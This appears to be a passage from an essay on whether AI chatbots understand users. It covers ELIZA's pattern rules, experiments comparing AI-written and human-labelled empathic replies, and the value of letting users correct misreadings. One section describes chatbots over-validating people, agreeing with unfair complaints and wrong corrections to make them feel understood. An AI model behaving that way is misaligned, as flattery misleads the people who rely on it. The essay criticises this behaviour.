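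In a related account, a state represents whatever selection or learning gave it the function of representing. This account only partly fits language models. Training may have given some state the function of representing what the current user wants, but the training data came from other people, and only the conversation connects that state to this traveller.

Others would look at how the system uses the state now. If Alex B. turns up in Alex's place and the therapist relies on the state to advise her, the state is now serving as a good guide to Alex B. Someone who favours history will reply that the therapist has mistaken her for Alex and is right about her by luck. The luck would show if the therapist said, "You told me about your brother in March," which would be true of Alex but not of Alex B., however well the advice suited her.

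Interventions give some support to the view that present use matters. When Holmov and colleagues push a model towards treating a user as poor, they use an average over many other people, so the change is not based on any information about this user. But if she is rich, it seems right to say that the model now has a false picture of *her*, because it will answer her questions as if she were poor.

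Another of their findings supports the view that history matters. The compact states for different users were very similar, and only about a fifth of each was specific to the user. The shared part amounted to a default user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning. The model might therefore be right about a middle-income European man before he had revealed anything. But it would be using the default to answer him, and it seems too generous to say that it had understood anything about him in particular.

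The two views will usually agree about a current goal. If a state changes when the traveller says her plans have changed, and then alters the reply she gets, both its history and its use connect it to her. A minute's conversation is enough history for that. Even the two patients are indistinguishable only until something new happens to one of them. If Alex leaves her job and tells the therapist, its state will change with her and may no longer fit Alex B.

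## Whether feeling understood shows that one is understood

Few people can look inside a machine they are talking to, so they usually judge whether it understood them by how its replies seem to them. *Felt understanding* is a person's experience of being understood, whether or not they are. One of the earliest chatbots showed how easily a machine can produce this experience.

### How ELIZA kept people talking

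Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how his program turned statements into questions. Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. When someone typed a sentence, the program went through roughly these steps:

1. It looked for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranked "I", because people who complain about everybody usually have someone particular in mind.
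2. It compared the sentence with patterns for that keyword. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, divides "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It built a reply from the pieces. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts the third piece, which gives "What makes you think I hate you".
4. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on", or reused something the person had typed earlier.

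Weizenbaum's program ELIZA could seem insightful when it reused something the user had said earlier. In his sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend insisted on the visit. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. A therapist who asked this would have noticed a connection, but ELIZA printed a stored sentence because it found no keyword in "Bullies".

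ELIZA had no model of the speaker and discarded almost everything people typed. Weizenbaum hoped a better version would notice if a man who had said he wasn't married later mentioned his wife, and would tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced.

It was very hard to convince some users that ELIZA wasn't human. Weizenbaum argued that the users supplied the understanding themselves. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Users took the same intentional stance towards ELIZA, so they kept their "sense of being heard and understood" and credited the program with knowledge and insight it didn't have.

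The feeling of being understood by ELIZA was easier to lose when someone needed an answer. In *Seventh Lecture. To Mind via Semantics*, Longuet-Higgins quotes what appears to be the conversation in which a vice-president lost patience with ELIZA, though in this version he is a salesman. He wanted to know if he could use the computer that morning. ELIZA responded with questions about why he wanted to know and whether it meant very much to him. When he said this was ridiculous, it responded with a question about what he meant by that. The salesman found out within a minute that ELIZA had not understood him, which somebody who mainly wants to talk may never discover.

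### The same kind of reply under two labels

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a reply from the effect of its supposed author. First, 501 people described a complex situation they were dealing with. Other participants wrote replies to some of them, and the chatbot Bing Chat wrote replies of similar length to the rest. Later, 456 of the 501 read and rated the reply to their own story. The researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, regardless of who had actually written it.

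*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page that reanalyses the data, measures each effect by *partial eta squared*. This is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, once we set aside what the other factors explain. For the effect of the label on feeling heard, it is

55.8 / (55.8 + 830) ≈ 0.063

where 55.8 is the variation due to the label and 830 is the variation that nothing in the experiment explains. The table gives the results as percentages.

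| What people rated | Effect of the real author | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| How far they felt heard | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| How accurately the reply captured what they said | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| How well the responder understood them | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| How connected they felt to the responder | 4.1% | 7.9% |

Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written to them. Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects essentially cancelled out. Labeling a reply as AI-written had much less effect on ratings of its accuracy, perhaps because people could check the reply against their own story. They had nothing comparable to check when rating their connection to the responder.

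Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote the replies and only the label, human or AI, varied. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply that they believed came from either an AI or another participant. Those who believed another participant had written the reply rated it as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from this group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time.

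Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this experiment with a newer model and 272 people. The average empathy rating was 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The label clearly affected how much the responder seemed to share people's feelings and care about them. Its effect on how well the responder seemed to understand them was smaller and not statistically significant.

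Each person saw a randomly assigned label, so the replies in the two groups were equally good on average. The ratings must therefore have depended on something other than the quality of the reply. The people who saw the human label were also crediting a person who did not exist and so had never read their story.

Someone who thinks empathy needs experience can argue that it is reasonable to value a human reply more. That may be true, but then the rating partly reflects a belief about whether a human or a machine wrote the reply. People got that belief from the researchers, and nothing in the reply could have shown them it was false.

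Knowing that a reply came from an AI doesn't always lower people's ratings enough to put it below a human reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose between a human reply and an AI reply, always with accurate labels. They chose the human more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher and felt more heard. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment with randomly assigned labels, because people may have chosen the AI when they expected it to do well.

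### Recognising a feeling, replying well and grasping an aim

A listener can recognise what someone feels without replying well, and can do both without grasping what the person is trying to achieve.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether responders recognised people's feelings. Each person rated six of their own emotions from 1 to 7, and the responder guessed the ratings. One participant gave 2 for happiness, 7 for sadness, 5 for fear, 5 for anger, 4 for surprise and 3 for disgust. The AI guessed 1, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 3, so its average error was

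(1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 6 ≈ 0.83

points. Overall, the AI was more accurate than the untrained people who wrote replies. Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, found something similar when they gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of people's emotional stories about their own lives. The models inferred the speakers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students did, although some of the students had watched the original videos and could use faces and voices too.

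Judging whether a reply is good is a different skill. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) examines 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three experts, three language models and a large group of non-experts answered a set of 21 questions about the conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the non-experts.

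Experts agreed well on whether a supporter asked questions or gave advice, but less well on whether the supporter demonstrated understanding, where median agreement was only 0.43. The question about understanding was how far the supporter used paraphrase to show it. ELIZA could also paraphrase, turning "my boyfriend made me come here" into "your boyfriend made you come here". A judge who follows the question closely is therefore assessing a sign of understanding that a very simple program can produce.

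People may also understand more than their replies suggest. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but fail to express it. A chatbot's reply may therefore be rated above an untrained friend's even if the friend understood at least as much.

None of these studies tested whether the responder had grasped the person's aim. The widower wants to avoid a quarrel with his daughter, who wants to clear his wife's wardrobe. A machine might recognise that he is sad and angry, tell him so in words that move him, and then advise him to forbid his daughter to enter the room. He would feel understood until he remembered that he wanted to avoid a quarrel. A person can also be understood without feeling understood. When a traveller's train is cancelled and a clerk tells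 her "Bus, stand C, run", he has grasped exactly what she wants, though she may feel that he barely listened.

### Correcting a misreading

The best reason to take the widower's verdict seriously is that he knows things about his situation that no observer does. If the machine says he wants to leave the wardrobe as it was, he can answer that he would let most of the clothes go but keep the blue coat. An expert with only a transcript couldn't have made that correction. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that outsiders miss a lot. In one set of conversations, the people who received the replies also rated them, and the experts' agreement with these recipients was only 0.11. Non-experts' agreement with the recipients was 0.33, though the researchers suspect that both groups rated generously.

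On *dialogical* accounts, people come to understand each other partly through correction. *Being Understood in Empathy* draws on work by Gillespie and Cornish (2010) to argue that two people reach understanding by stating, comparing and revising their interpretations. Neither has complete access to the other's perspective, so each must respond to what the other says and accept that they may be wrong. The paper calls this *reciprocal epistemic accountability*. It adds that people often start such a conversation before they have put their thoughts and feelings clearly into words. The widower may not know that the coat is what matters until someone asks which things he would miss.

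This account fits the widower's conversation better than the traveller's. The traveller knew she wanted to board, and the clerk understood this before she had reacted to his answer. The paper also treats the feeling of being understood as an integral part of empathic interaction. That feeling can't be enough for understanding, because some of ELIZA's users had it. ELIZA lacked the accountability, since nothing anyone typed could make it revise an interpretation.

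### When agreement feels like understanding

A machine that agrees with people gives them little reason to correct it. If the widower complains about his daughter and the machine calls her heartless, he may feel understood. But she may be clearing the wardrobe because she can't bear to watch him look at it. Groh, one of Kumar's co-authors, warns against "over-validation" in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*. An example is assuring someone that they did everything right to avoid telling them a hard truth.

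Letting a person correct the machine doesn't solve this problem, because a flattering machine also accepts wrong corrections. If the widower says his daughter never loved her mother, it will agree. In a dialogical account, accountability has to be reciprocal, so the machine must sometimes question what he says, perhaps by reminding him that his daughter visited every day.

A reply can also feel personal when it would suit almost anyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes the psychologist Mark Thornton's comparison of chatbots' empathy to the guesses of an animal's weight that Francis Galton collected at a livestock fair in 1906. The average was more accurate than most individual guesses because independent errors cancelled out. Thornton thinks that a chatbot similarly combines what many people have written to comfort one another, without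 their individual lapses. If Thornton is right, a chatbot's reply to the widower could be better than most friends would manage and still reflect very little about him.

People can also be wrong when they deny that someone understands them. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of a parent's empathy doesn't depend on whether the child believes it is genuine. The same seems true of understanding, since a child can insist that her parents don't understand her and later realize that they did.

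### Exchanges in which the verdict counts

The person's verdict is good evidence if it would probably have been different had the machine misunderstood. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the machine has and hasn't grasped the widower's aim. Suppose also that he will feel understood 90% of the time if it has, and 80% of the time if it has merely been warm and agreeable. Once he reports feeling understood, the probability that it has grasped his aim is

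0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

so his report has told us almost nothing. If the conversation gives him such good opportunities to notice a mistake that he would feel understood only 20% of the time after one, the probability becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

These figures are invented, but they show why we should try to make misunderstandings easier to notice. Weizenbaum recognised this in 1966. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, not whether it can keep a conversation going. He also thought a program like ELIZA would have to reveal its misunderstandings instead of concealing them.

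The machine should say something specific enough to be wrong. It might tell a widower whose daughter wants to clear the wardrobe, "You don't mind her clearing the wardrobe, as long as you choose what stays." He can easily reject that, whereas he could hardly reject "This must be so painful for you." If he corrects the machine, it should use the correction in what it does next, for example by drafting a message that asks his daughter to leave a coat he wants to keep and thanks her for the rest. His judgment that he was or wasn't understood is better evidence after he has read the draft, and better still after he has sent it and seen whether they quarrelled. By then it is good evidence of whether the machine grasped his aim, but still weak evidence of whether the machine cares.

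Researchers could also show him two replies, one to his own message and one to another widower's, without saying who or what wrote them. If he feels equally understood by both, his feeling is no evidence that the machine has understood anything about him in particular.
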